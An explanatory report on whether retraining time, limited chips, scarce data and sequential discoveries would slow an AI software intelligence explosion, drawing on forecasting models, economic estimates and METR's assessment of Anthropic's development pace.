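A developer who finds a better training method has to train a new model to benefit from it, which can take months. This delay is an obvious objection to forecasts of a software intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve the methods for building their successors faster and faster without extra chips.

Suppose researchers spend 12 months developing better methods and then three months training a model with them, so a new generation arrives every 15 months. If AI systems did the research ten times as fast, the cycle would take 4.2 months, and progress would be about 3.6 times as fast. Even instant research could not shorten the cycle below three months, so progress could speed up at most fivefold.

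### Using better methods to shorten training

In Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Tom Davidson disputes the assumption that training has to keep taking three months. The argument depends on software doublings, improvements in methods that let the same computation do the work of twice as much. Developers normally use these improvements to train a more capable model, but they could instead train one as capable as the previous one with half the computation, which would take half as long on the same chips.

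Davidson estimates that once AI systems do all the research, software has to double about five times before software progress becomes twice as fast. This number is very uncertain and could be as low as two or higher than ten. For the whole cycle to become twice as fast, training also has to take half as long. Davidson therefore adds a sixth doubling, which goes entirely into faster training rather than a smarter model. With this extra doubling, progress still accelerates, but more gradually.

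To calculate the delay, suppose that the first software doubling takes one month. If the pace doubles after every five doublings, each one takes 2^(−1/5), or 87%, as long as the one before. Adding up all the shrinking steps gives

1 + 2^(−1/5) + 2^(−2/5) + … = 1 ÷ (1 − 2^(−1/5)) ≈ 7.7 months

With six doublings, each step takes 89% as long as the last, and the total is 9.2 months, or about 20% longer. These totals include infinitely many doublings, but real software would reach some limit first, so they are useful mainly for comparing cases.

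| Doublings needed without retraining | With retraining | Total time without | Total time with | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2.0 months | 3.4 months | 71% |
| 2 | 3 | 3.4 months | 4.8 months | 42% |
| 5 | 6 | 7.7 months | 9.2 months | 19% |
| 10 | 11 | 14.9 months | 16.4 months | 10% |

The percentage is much higher in the first row, Davidson's very aggressive case, but the delay is about 1.4 months in every row. If the first doubling took two months instead of one, the delay would be about 2.9 months. On this analysis, retraining noticeably moderates the most extreme forecasts and has little effect on the others.

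### Starting from a 100-day run

Davidson also made a simple spreadsheet model, in which retraining causes a much longer delay. It starts when a developer has just used 10²⁹ FLOP over 100 days to train an AI system that can do all AI research. Software is then doubling about once a month, roughly ten times as fast as in early 2025. The developer keeps the same chips and uses half of them to look for better methods and half to continue training the model.

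Better methods make little difference at first, because the model has already had 100 days of training with the old ones. Training on half the chips adds only 0.5% of the original run's computation per day. After 60 days, methods are four times as efficient, but the model's total effective training has risen only from 1 × 10²⁹ to 1.6 × 10²⁹ FLOP. (Effective training is the computation the original methods would have needed for the same result.) The total reaches 2.5 × 10²⁹ by day 100 and 13 × 10²⁹ by day 200. As the total grows, the model becomes more productive at research, and progress speeds up.

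For comparison, a second version has no retraining, so all the chips go to research and each new method improves the AI researchers immediately. The table shows how many months pass before software goes to infinity in the spreadsheet.

| Doublings needed to double the pace | No retraining | Retraining, after a 100-day first run | Retraining, after a 30-day first run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 | 27 | 16 |
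| 3 | 5 | 16 | 10 |
| 2 | 3 | 10 | not given |
| 1.5 | 1.3 | 4.6 | 3.2 |

Retraining makes the explosion about three times as long after a 100-day training run and about twice as long after a 30-day run. Davidson's main example is the second row, where the explosion takes 16 months instead of five. The first row, where it takes more than two years instead of eight months, is closer to Davidson's central estimate of five doublings. The last row is extreme in two ways, because its initial software doubling time is also shorter, at about two weeks instead of the five or six in the other rows.

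Forethought presents the analysis as a rough research note. It concludes that an explosion is unlikely to finish within ten months if training still takes about three months when AI takes over the research. A faster explosion becomes much more plausible if training runs take a month or less.

### Why one answer is 20% and the other is threefold

The two calculations start from different training times. In the first, developers gradually shorten training as software progress speeds up, so a three-month run takes only about nine days by the time progress is ten times as fast. The spreadsheet assumes that a run still takes 100 days when progress is that fast. Davidson considers the spreadsheet more realistic if AI takes over research suddenly, and the first calculation more realistic if it does so gradually.

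If software doubled every month, Epoch AI's formula for the longest worthwhile run would give only 1.4 months, which is closer to the 30-day column. Developers would therefore have a strong reason to shorten their runs. But training runs have been getting longer, so a developer that didn't expect this pace could easily be in the middle of a long run when it began. It could stop that run and start a shorter one, but it would lose some of the work already done.

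The spreadsheet's delay also comes partly from sharing chips. All the chips do research in the version without retraining, but only half do in the version with it. Halving the research chips would by itself double the length of the explosion in the version without retraining. Continued training makes up for some of this by improving the model, so the two effects are hard to separate, but the threefold delay is clearly not all waiting time. A developer could also use more of the chips for research, which would speed up the search for methods but slow the training that puts them to use.

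### Does training have to start from scratch?

In the spreadsheet, the developer keeps training the original model, which retains everything it has learned, and better methods improve each new day of training. This assumption is reasonable for better data or a better reinforcement learning method, but not for a new network design that requires new weights.

Davidson links to a version by Ege Erdil in which each new model has to start from scratch, but reports no results from it. Going by the spreadsheet's numbers, this would probably be slower, at least early on. If the developer waits 60 days, until methods are four times as efficient, and then starts a new model on half the chips, the new model takes another 50 days to match the original's 10²⁹ FLOP of effective training. It therefore only catches up on day 110, whereas a model trained continuously would have had 2.5 times as much effective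 training as the original by day 100.

Starting from scratch becomes less of a disadvantage as methods improve. If methods were 100 times as efficient as the original ones, the same half of the chips could match the original run in two days, so discarding the old training would hardly matter.

### Can developers keep shortening training?

Both calculations assume that halving the computation halves the training time. Davidson warns that retraining could cause a much longer delay if developers can't divide training among enough chips.

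A pretraining run half as long can efficiently use only about a quarter of the computation. One software doubling halves the computation needed, so a run already at the limit needs two doublings to finish in half the time. In Davidson's central case, the pace would then double after seven software doublings instead of six. The total time would be 10.6 months, 37% longer than without retraining.

It is unclear whether this limit would apply. Davidson's starting run uses about eight times the computation that the basic estimate allows for a 100-day run. But that estimate is very rough, and Epoch AI's more optimistic one would put the limit well above Davidson's starting run.

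Reinforcement learning on long tasks looks harder to shorten. In the example of 500 updates with four-hour rollouts, halving the number of updates would cut the run from 83 days to about 42. Halving the arithmetic behind each token might save much less time, because tests and other outside software would run no faster. Some software doublings would therefore shorten post-training by less than half, or not at all, so the developer would need more of them to double the pace of the whole cycle.

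Overlap between research and training has the opposite effect. The calculation with five or six doublings treats the two as separate stages, but researchers keep working while a model trains and can apply some of their improvements to it. The spreadsheet assumes they overlap completely, so research never stops and the AI researchers benefit from each day's training immediately. In practice, a developer would have to test a new checkpoint before using it for research, so the benefits would arrive in steps.

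### Improvements that need no retraining

Davidson's figures for retraining leave out improvements to an existing model, such as better instructions, better tools and software that runs the model with less computation. If a developer halves the computation needed for each token, it can run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips right away. Davidson thinks the version without retraining reasonably describes such improvements, perhaps including fine-tuning, and that they could allow a very fast explosion if they were large enough.

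Some of these gains are already substantial. Speculative decoding made Reflection's Beam generate text up to three times as fast. But an explosion would need repeated doublings, and each such method gives only a one-time gain.

In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) argues that the fastest improvements would run out early. For example, an AI agent might need seconds to redesign its scaffold, the software that gives it instructions and tools. It could repeat this many times, but Ord expects the gains to stop quickly if the model inside the scaffold stays the same. Better pretraining takes months, and a successor to the machines that make today's most advanced chips could take decades.

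This is a good reason to expect quick improvements to help most at the beginning. They could double or quadruple how much research an existing model does while its successor is training. To keep progress accelerating after that, the developer would probably need better weights as well.

### Training that never finishes

*AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, handles the delay by making training continuous. The fictional company OpenBrain frequently updates Agent-1, its first important research model, with additional data and partly retrains it to fix weaknesses. According to the scenario, "finishes training" is already "a bit of a misnomer".

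In January 2027, the company begins training Agent-2 almost continuously with reinforcement learning, updating the weights every day using data that the previous day's version generated. Agent-2 triples the speed of the company's progress on algorithms.

In the scenario, a superhuman coder arrives in March 2027 and superintelligence follows in December. *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025), the forecast behind the scenario, is slightly slower, with a median of about one year between the two, assuming no increase in training computation. For each step along the way, it estimates how long human researchers would need on their own and then how much AI would speed them up.

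| Step | Human researchers alone | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| From a superhuman coder to an AI that matches the best human AI researcher but works faster | 4 years | about 4 months |
| From there to an AI vastly better than any human AI researcher | 19 years | about 4 months |
| From there to superintelligence, far beyond humans at every mental task | 95 years | about 2 months |

These are medians with very wide ranges. The range for the 95-year estimate, for instance, runs from 2.4 years to a million. The first row also leaves out a 15% chance that the superhuman coder is already good enough at research to count as the next milestone.

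The simulation has no separate step for retraining. Kokotajlo and Lifland say that developers can apply better algorithms "almost immediately" to train better AI systems. Their method also speeds up any training time included in the human estimates. They assume a pace 250 times faster than normal at the start of the last step, which would shorten a three-month run to about nine hours.

They do give a reason why slow steps might matter less than they seem to. Suppose running experiments takes half of researchers' time and AI can't speed it up. Progress could still more than double if AI chose much better experiments. Similarly, a training run could take as long as before but produce a much larger improvement. This is a good answer to the claim that slow training puts a fixed ceiling on progress, but it does not show that several generations of models could fit into two months.

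Daily training is already possible outside the scenario, since Cursor can update its coding model every five hours. But the more usual practice, which Transformer describes, is to change the weights in large chunks before deployment. Daily updates remove the wait for a finished model, but they don't make a day's training more effective, and a new network design would still need its own training run.

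Later forecasts are more cautious. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (December 2025) moved the forecast for full automation of coding about three to five years later, largely because it predicts that AI will speed up research less before then. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, put the AI 2027 forecast towards the aggressive end of their range. By a rough calculation, their model gives about a 20% chance of an explosion faster than AI 2027's median.

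### When the cycle can't get any shorter

Davidson's 20% figure depends on training time shrinking towards zero, because infinitely many doublings have to fit into 9.2 months. Ord examines what happens if training time can't shrink that far.

Economists often model self-improvement with an equation such as

rate of improvement = *k* × *A*^*r*

Here *A* is the AI system's ability, *k* is a constant and *r* measures how strongly greater ability speeds up further improvement. If *r* is 1, ability grows exponentially. If *r* is greater than 1, ability goes to infinity in a finite time. The equation assumes that every improvement starts contributing to the next one immediately. Ord replaces this continuous process with separate cycles that each take time to finish.

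Ability can then go to infinity by a definite date only if it keeps rising without limit as the cycles continue and the cycles shrink so quickly that infinitely many fit into a finite time. Cycles of 1, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 of a year and so on add up to two years, but cycles of 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 of a year and so on shrink too slowly, so their total grows without limit. If cycles have a minimum length, ability stays finite at every date, however large the gain from each cycle.

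Suppose each new model is twice as productive at AI research as the one before. The first cycle takes six months, and each later cycle takes half as long as the previous one until it reaches the minimum length. The table shows productivity as a multiple of the starting level.

| Shortest possible cycle | After 12 months | After 24 months |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 4 times | 16 times |
| 3 months | 8 times | 128 times |
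| 1 month | 16 times | about 65,000 times |
| No minimum | no limit | no limit |

Once the retraining cycle reaches its minimum length, productivity doubles at regular intervals, so growth is exponential at a constant rate. If each generation instead added a fixed amount to productivity, growth would be only linear.

Progress can keep accelerating even with a minimum cycle length, because the gain from each cycle can grow. If the first model doubled productivity, the second quadrupled it, the third octupled it, and so on, productivity after six models would be about two million times its starting level. With six-month cycles, that would take three years. Ord considers a fixed percentage gain per cycle quite plausible. He describes an explosion that speeds up while cycles get shorter, continues at a high exponential rate once they can't get any shorter, and levels off as the possible improvements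 run out.

The delay in sending messages between chips sets a minimum time for pretraining, but it is very short. At 4.3 milliseconds a step, the 450,000 steps planned for the largest K2-Horizon model would take about half an hour. No developer has enough chips to approach that speed with a frontier model, so for now the minimum depends on how much computation a useful model needs. Even if better methods let developers pretrain with very little computation, long rollouts and safety tests could keep the retraining cycle at days or weeks. A legal waiting period would deliberately set a longer minimum.

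### Faster research with the same delay

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, approaches the problem by asking whether one small improvement leads to larger ones later. The answer depends on a reproduction number, similar to the one for an infectious disease:

*R* = share of the gain that reaches the next model × strength of the feedback ÷ rate at which progress gets harder

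The strength of the feedback, *R*, is how much a more capable model raises the productivity of later research. The effect of a small improvement grows from one cycle to the next if *R* is above 1 and fades if it is below 1. Overall progress may still be fast when *R* is below 1.

The delay before an improvement helps with further research limits how quickly its effect can grow:

maximum growth in a year = *R*^(1 ÷ delay in years)

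With an *R* of 2 and a six-month delay, the effect can grow at most fourfold a year. Faster research only brings growth closer to that maximum. The table applies Burtsev's equation to three research speeds, keeping *R* at 2.

| Research speed | Yearly growth with no delay | Yearly growth with a six-month delay |
|---|---|---|
| Starting speed | 2.7 times | 1.7 times |
| 10 times as fast | about 22,000 times | 3.2 times |
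| 100 times as fast | 10⁴³ times | 3.9 times |

The starting speed is arbitrary, and the equation describes small changes around an existing trend, so these numbers are not forecasts of AI progress. They do show that even a huge increase in research speed can achieve little if the delay stays the same. Cutting the delay from six months to one month would raise the maximum from fourfold to about 4,100-fold a year.

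The transition to superintelligence can be very fast even with a six-month delay. Burtsev uses that delay in four scenarios with different strengths of feedback. In the strongest, AI goes from general human-level ability to superintelligence in 0.45 years, compared with 72 years without feedback. The transition is shorter than the delay, so all the AI help during it reflects the abilities of models from before human-level AI. Progress was already fast enough to finish the transition before newer models could contribute. Burtsev chose the thresholds and the strength of the feedback for illustration, so the result shows only that such a transition is mathematically possible.

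Mathematical limits on acceleration are also a poor guide to safety. Ord points out that if AI made research ten times as fast and progress never accelerated again, each year would still bring as much progress as humans alone would make in a decade.

Ord suggests that governments could require frontier developers to report their generation times, especially for pretraining and reinforcement learning. Performance figures alone aren't enough to determine whether an explosion has a natural speed limit. If an AI system's ability grew by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after, progress would be accelerating, but the cause could be shorter cycles or larger gains from each cycle.

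## Could a shortage of computing power or data hold back self-improvement?

A company that had automated AI research could run a vast number of AI researchers, but they would all have to share its chips. Researchers usually can't tell whether a new training method works until they train a model with it, and even a small test can occupy chips for hours. If the number of researchers grew a thousandfold but the number of chips didn't, most of the new researchers would be waiting to run their tests.

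Because a software intelligence explosion has to happen without extra chips, it depends on how far extra thinking can make up for missing experiments.

### How much extra researchers can make up for

Economists use the elasticity of substitution, σ, to measure how much a company changes its mix of two inputs when their relative price changes. If σ is 2 and chips become 1% cheaper relative to staff, the company uses about 2% more chips per employee. If σ is 0, the company needs chips and staff in fixed proportions, whatever they cost.

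A standard formula connects σ to research output:

output = (½ × chips^*ρ* + ½ × researchers^*ρ*)^(1/*ρ*), where *ρ* = 1 − 1/σ

Suppose chips, researchers and output all start at 1, and the number of researchers grows while the number of chips stays fixed. The table shows output as a multiple of its starting level.

| σ | 10 times the researchers | 100 times | 1 million times | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
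| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.71 | 2.4 | 3.9 | 5.6 | 5.7 |
| 0.83 | 2.8 | 6.0 | 24 | 32 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | 1,000 | none |
| 2 | 4.3 | 30 | about 250,000 | none |

When σ is below 1, ρ is negative, so the researchers' part of the sum shrinks towards zero as their number grows. The chips' part then sets a ceiling. Progress would slow after reaching the ceiling, because the same experiments would yield less as ideas get harder to find.

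### Estimates from four companies

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate σ for AI research. They collected figures on staff, wages, chip prices and training computation at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They then looked at how much research computing per employee rose as chips became cheaper relative to staff.

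The first version of the model uses computing power itself as the input and gives a σ of 2.58, which means extra researchers could easily make up for a shortage of chips. The second version instead counts experiments close in size to the company's largest training runs, and gives a σ of −0.10. σ can't be negative in the model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra researchers would achieve nothing without more large experiments.

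An invented example shows how the same data can give opposite answers. Suppose the price of computing halves while staff and wages stay the same, and the company's largest training run and its research computing both grow tenfold. In the first version, computing became cheaper and the company bought ten times as much, which suggests that it readily replaces labour with chips. In the second, a frontier-sized experiment became five times as expensive, but the company still ran as many per researcher as before, which suggests that it could not replace those experiments with labour.

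Whitfill and Wu repeated the analysis with different data:

| Data | Observations | σ for computing | σ for frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main results | 27 | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| 2020 onwards | 16 | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| DeepMind only | 11 | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Different chip prices | 27 | 0.89 | −0.13 |

The paper describes its results as similar throughout, but 0.89 is below 1, so calculating chip prices differently is enough to remove the finding that researchers can easily replace chips. The estimate for 2020 onwards has a standard error of 0.67, so the true value could also be below 1.

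The figures for research computing are the weakest part of the data. Whitfill and Wu assumed that every company always spent a third as much on research computing as on training, based on one press report about OpenAI in 2024. Getting the ratio wrong doesn't matter if the true ratio was constant, but if it changed over time, the second estimate could be badly wrong, because the assumption keeps the number of frontier experiments fixed.

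The sample of four companies, all growing quickly, can't show whether σ is above or below 1. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026), which Whitfill and Wu co-wrote, calls the findings inconclusive. The four-company study is more useful for showing that the answer depends on whether researchers need experiments that grow along with the largest models.

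### Davidson's reasons to expect a looser limit

Sceptics have also used values of σ estimated for other industries. According to Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), these would limit AI software progress to between two and 100 times its current speed. An estimate of 0.7 for American manufacturing gives a limit of about six times.

Davidson argues there that a limit below ten is implausible. The manufacturing studies typically cover periods when the ratio of workers to equipment changed only about twofold, whereas an explosion would change it by many factors of ten. The studies also measure the effect of adding workers, but AI researchers would become smarter and faster as well as more numerous. In the long run, companies can reorganise their work to suit a new mix of inputs, and Davidson thinks AI researchers could do this in days or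 weeks.

Smaller experiments could also get more out of each chip. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) examined 36 pretraining methods used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and found that developers could have invented about half of them with no more than eight H100 chips. The experiments behind the transformer, the network design that most language models use, took about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, while Olmo 3's pretraining took about 26,000 times as much.

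Barnett's figures leave out failed experiments and many later tests at larger scale, so the real totals were higher. The figures have been growing about 2.5-fold a year. If that continues, a typical new method in 2028 would take about 10²⁴ FLOP to develop, or a month on 1,000 H100 chips at 40% utilisation.

Davidson also expects AI researchers to choose experiments better and stop unpromising ones early. Tests in 2026 found that AI agents were still poor at this. R&D World's *AI agents with $3,000 budget flunk open-ended AI research assignment* describes agents that spent up to six days on questions from unpublished research papers. They ran hundreds of experiments without help, but struggled to decide which hypothesis was worth a week of computing and when to give up on one. The original researchers rejected both papers the agents produced.

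METR found a similar weakness when agents tried to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. Cunningham and colleagues report that the agents quickly found cheap improvements, but the gains levelled off after a few thousand dollars of spending per run. Returns to spending on human researchers fell much more slowly. These results are for particular models, and The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric to calculate exactly when AI agents become* notes that the newest generation could produce different results.

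More efficient methods would help too, because each doubling of software efficiency lets the same chips run twice as many experiments on models of a given ability. That doesn't help if researchers need frontier-sized experiments, because better methods also make frontier models more capable. Davidson replies that training runs have grown faster than the world's supply of chips for a decade, so the number of possible frontier-sized experiments has fallen. If those experiments were essential, progress in methods should have slowed.

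Davidson's best guess for σ is between about 0.83 and 1. Davidson expects the exact value within this range to matter little in the early stages, but in the formula above it makes a difference fairly soon. With 1,000 times as many researchers, progress would be about 32 times as fast if σ is 1 and 10 times as fast if it is 0.83. Davidson gives a 10–40% chance of an explosion despite limited computing power, defined as at least a 100,000-fold increase in effective training computation within a year on the same hardware.

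### Slower returns without a ceiling

A limited supply of chips could prevent an explosion even if σ is 1 and there is no ceiling. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) looks at the returns to research, *r*. If doubling all research inputs doubles the efficiency of software, *r* is 1; if it quadruples the efficiency, *r* is 2. Progress can accelerate by itself only if *r* is above 1.

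Their figures for OpenAI imply an *r* of about 0.96 when researchers and chips grow together. About two-thirds of the research budget went to computing. If only the other third can grow, *r* falls to about 0.32. Their estimates of *r* for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models, based on counts of published papers, were above 1 but fell below it after the same correction.

These estimates are very uncertain. For example, OpenAI benefits from university research that its own spending doesn't include, and counting it would probably raise *r*. But the correction for fixed chips is large, so an explosion would require either returns well above 1 or researchers who can substitute for chips more easily than this calculation assumes.

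### Findings that appear only at large scale

Davidson's argument from history has a gap. Frontier-sized experiments became rarer over the past decade, but training runs became much larger. If new methods help mainly in large runs, past progress still depended on a growing supply of chips.

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, found evidence for this. An earlier study had estimated that better methods made pretraining 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues tested many of those methods on small models and found a combined gain of less than tenfold. When they added published estimates for methods they did not test, the total was still less than 100-fold.

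They then compared transformers of several sizes with LSTMs, the older design that transformers replaced. Transformers needed about an eighth of the computation LSTMs did to reach an easy target for predicting text, and 1/29 to reach a harder one. Extending the trend to the size of training runs in 2023 gives a 352-fold advantage. The switch to transformers and a better balance between model size and training data together accounted for 88% of the total gain they could explain, measured on a logarithmic scale.

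With a fixed number of chips, developers would miss such gains. They might also overlook good ideas, because a method can look unimpressive or even harmful in a small experiment and still work well in a large one. *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025) similarly concludes that the methods that help most at large scale take the most computation to find and confirm.

The 352-fold figure is a long extrapolation, since the largest transformer in the experiments had only 29 million weights. The study also stops at 2023 and does not test the effects of data or reinforcement learning. The transformer was clearly better even in small runs, and its inventors trained all their models on a single machine with eight chips. The example is good evidence that some gains grow with scale, but weaker evidence that small experiments would miss them.

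Developers may also have found methods that suit large runs because they were planning ever larger runs. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that researchers with a fixed number of chips would instead look for methods that make better use of small runs. This is plausible, but nobody knows how many such methods exist. In a 2026 article on data, Forethought accepts that this limit could very plausibly block an explosion. If progress in methods were half as fast without growth in training computation, the estimate of *r* would also halve.

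### Would data run out?

Developers have improved models partly by training them on more text and more human-made tasks. OpenAI reportedly paid more than 100 former investment bankers about $150 an hour to build financial models as training examples. The number of experts can't double every month, and copying experts no longer helps once AI systems are better than them. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* adds that AI will probably need new approaches to learn as much from each example as people do.

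Forethought's article replies that an explosion doesn't need ever larger datasets. Forecasts of an explosion extend the trend in software progress, in which models reach the same ability with less computation and data. Researchers can also use the same data in every experiment. The plan would be to automate AI research first, then have the automated researchers invent a way of learning that needs no more examples than a person does.

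The weak point is how much of the past trend came from more efficient learning. Forethought concedes that it is unclear how much better language models have become at learning from limited data, and that much of the measured progress in methods may have come from better data, often made or selected by people. If so, extending the trend assumes that AI can replace those people.

Programs and AI models can already do part of the work of producing training data, as they did for Olmo 3's automatically checked problems. Checking an answer is often easier than finding it, so the data can keep improving beyond the level of human experts. But AI systems would have to use scarce computing power to produce this data.

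Training data would also be scarce for new methods. Today's models learned about transformers from huge numbers of articles, tutorials and programs. A method that an AI invented last week would have none of these, so AIs doing research might understand it less well than the methods it replaced. Developers could generate thousands of examples of the new method in use, but this would take time and computing power.

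Forethought expects data problems to slow an intelligence explosion without stopping it from accelerating. Suppose that without these problems, AI would take four months to go from human level to somewhat above it, and one more month to reach superintelligence. If data problems make each step 50% longer, the first takes six months and the second six weeks, which is still much faster. The steps would stop getting shorter only if the second took six months instead of one. This depends on data problems not getting much worse from one step to the next. Forethought would be surprised if they more than doubled the length of an explosion, but thinks they could significantly delay the automation of AI research before the explosion begins.

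### Ideas that have to come in order

Some discoveries depend on earlier ones. Nobody could improve the transformer before someone invented it, and even a million researchers can't start the twelfth step of a project if they need the result of the eleventh. Ho and Whitfill point out that the usual economic model doesn't account for this dependence. In that model, a sudden and unlimited supply of researchers would produce unlimited progress almost at once.

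Computer scientists use Amdahl's law for a similar problem:

speed-up = 1 ÷ (*s* + (1 − *s*) ÷ *N*)

*N* is the number of workers and *s* is the share of the work that has to happen in order. If *s* is 10%, ten workers finish 5.3 times as fast as one, 1,000 workers finish 9.9 times as fast, and no number of workers can finish more than ten times as fast.

*The Novelty Bottleneck* (Liang, 2026) applies the same idea to people working with AI agents. The part that can't be divided consists of decisions so new that the agent can't predict what the person wants. More agents speed up the routine work between new insights, but not the chain of insights itself. The model leaves out AI systems that set their own goals, and Liang says agents that learn during a task could break the pattern. The model therefore describes research with humans in charge better than it describes fully automated research.

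Even with full automation, some steps would have to happen one after another. If 20 discoveries depend on one another and each needs a week-long experiment, they take at least 20 weeks. Adding AI workers wouldn't lower that minimum for these 20 discoveries, but shortening each experiment to a day would cut it to 20 days. A large workforce could also find a better idea at each step, so that fewer steps were needed. This limit therefore matters least if small, quick experiments are reliable, and much more if each discovery needs a large training run.

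### Evidence that could settle the disagreement

An AI company could randomly assign some research teams twice as many chips and others twice as many researchers. If the extra researchers achieved little without extra chips, σ would be low. Cunningham and colleagues suggest making such an experiment cheaper by using AI researchers instead of people. It would be cheaper still to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the staff, twice the computing power, or both.

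Ho and Whitfill also propose checking how well methods discovered in small training runs work in large ones. If small runs nearly always identify the best methods, Davidson's case becomes much stronger. If the ranking of methods often changes with scale, AI researchers will need large experiments. Few organisations can run this test properly, because it requires a frontier-sized training run.

Researchers could estimate how much data contributed to past gains by training old network designs on new datasets, and new designs on old datasets. If most of the gains came from data that people made or selected, Forethought's reply would look weaker.

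OpenAI may already be running a real-world test of how much computing power limits self-improvement. It reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used to run AI for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. If its methods improve much faster while its computing for experiments grows at the usual rate, that would be evidence that computing power limits progress only loosely. Outsiders would need the company's figures for both rates, and companies are reluctant to publish such details. Anthropic redacted the evidence METR found most useful in assessing the company, according to Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*.

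Cunningham and colleagues also estimate that progress would accelerate by itself if each one-point rise in Epoch AI's index of model ability made research at least 15% more productive. The index had risen roughly 16 points since early 2025 when Anthropic's staff reported that AI made them about four times as productive. That works out at 9% per point, and Cunningham and colleagues think the staff's figure is probably too high. But they expect the gain per point to be rising, so the average since early 2025 may understate what the newest models add.

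## Is the time between models getting shorter?

DeepSeek launched V3 on 26 December 2024 and its next new base model, V4, 484 days later, on 24 April 2026. In between, it released four models built on V3, so it launched a model every 97 days on average. Either number could count as the time between models, depending on whether you include models built on an existing base.

By the stricter count, DeepSeek slowed down, because V2 came out in May 2024, less than eight months before V3. Two intervals are too few to show a trend, and most developers reveal too little for outsiders to count their base models.

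### What release dates leave out

| Developer | Model | Release | Base model |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | new |
| OpenAI | GPT-5 | August 2025 | unclear |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | unclear |
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | new |
| OpenAI | GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | unclear |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | unclear |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | unclear |
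| Anthropic | Claude Mythos | held back from February to June 2026 | probably new |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 5.5 | 22 September 2026 | unclear |
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 | 9 November 2026 | unclear |
| Google | Gemini 3 Pro | 18 November 2025 | probably new |
| Google | Gemini 4 (four models) | mid-October to 18 November 2026 | probably new |
| DeepSeek | R1, updated R1, V3.1, V3.2 | January to December 2025 | V3 |
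| DeepSeek | V4 | 24 April 2026 | new |

"Probably new" is a guess, based on a new main version number for Google and a much larger training run for Mythos. GPT-5 also had a new number, but its final run used less computation than GPT-4.5's, so a new number alone doesn't show that the base model is new. About 18 months passed between GPT-4.5 and GPT-6 Astra, the two OpenAI models in the table that clearly had new base models. The real gap between new base models may be shorter, because a model released between those two could also have had one.

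Launches also tend to come in clusters. OpenAI, xAI, Google and Anthropic all released models within a few weeks in November 2025. The newsletter *AI 144 thanks for the models* had judged Gemini 3 Pro the best model available, but that judgment lasted about five hours. The companies had been working in parallel, so the gap between two launches doesn't show how long either model took to build. The same can be true within one company. Tech Trenches lists September and November launch dates, 48 days apart, for Anthropic's latest models, but Anthropic could easily have been working on all of them at once.

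More frequent releases can even make steady progress look faster. Suppose a company's best internal model improves by one point a month. If the company releases a model every six months, the public version is on average three months behind. Switching to monthly releases cuts the average lag to half a month, so the public record gains an extra 2.5 points during the switch even though development hasn't sped up. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* corrects for this by connecting record-setting releases with sloping lines instead of steps. Its main conclusions were the same with and without the correction.

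### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

The best outside evidence on a company's real pace is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff worked with Anthropic's internal data from 12 August to 29 October. They saw test scores for unreleased models, records of pretraining, reinforcement learning and training computation, and forecasts for a future model, and interviewed about 15 key employees. AI companies give METR access to models but don't pay it for its evaluations, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*.

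METR measured progress with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark scores into a single scale. Anthropic's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

METR judges, partly from evidence it could not publish, that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. The estimate doesn't show whether Anthropic finished models more often or made larger improvements with each one.

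### Three unreleased models

Part of the acceleration appears only in models that Anthropic has not released. The system card for Claude Haiku 5.5 gave an earlier estimate of 1.7. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's figure is higher because it includes newer, unreleased models.

METR calls three of them Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4. They finished training in July, August–September and September–October respectively, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Anthropic tested how well Model 2 could substitute for the company's researchers. It scored 62.8%, compared with 50.3% for Mythos 5, according to thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report*. A list of public releases would leave out Model 2, although it may have been more useful for research than any model on the list.

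The three dates show little about how long each run took, because they only mark when the runs ended. Three six-week runs done one after another could end on the same dates as three six-month runs started six weeks apart.

Some of the runs may not have included any pretraining. *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026) notes that Model 2 and an early version of Model 3 have the same dates as public models on METR's chart, and infers that each is a different checkpoint of the same pretrained model as its public counterpart. Their scores differ from the public models' by only 1.6 to 1.7 points, or about three weeks of progress at the recent rate. Matching dates are weak evidence, but the inference is consistent with how other developers reuse a base model.

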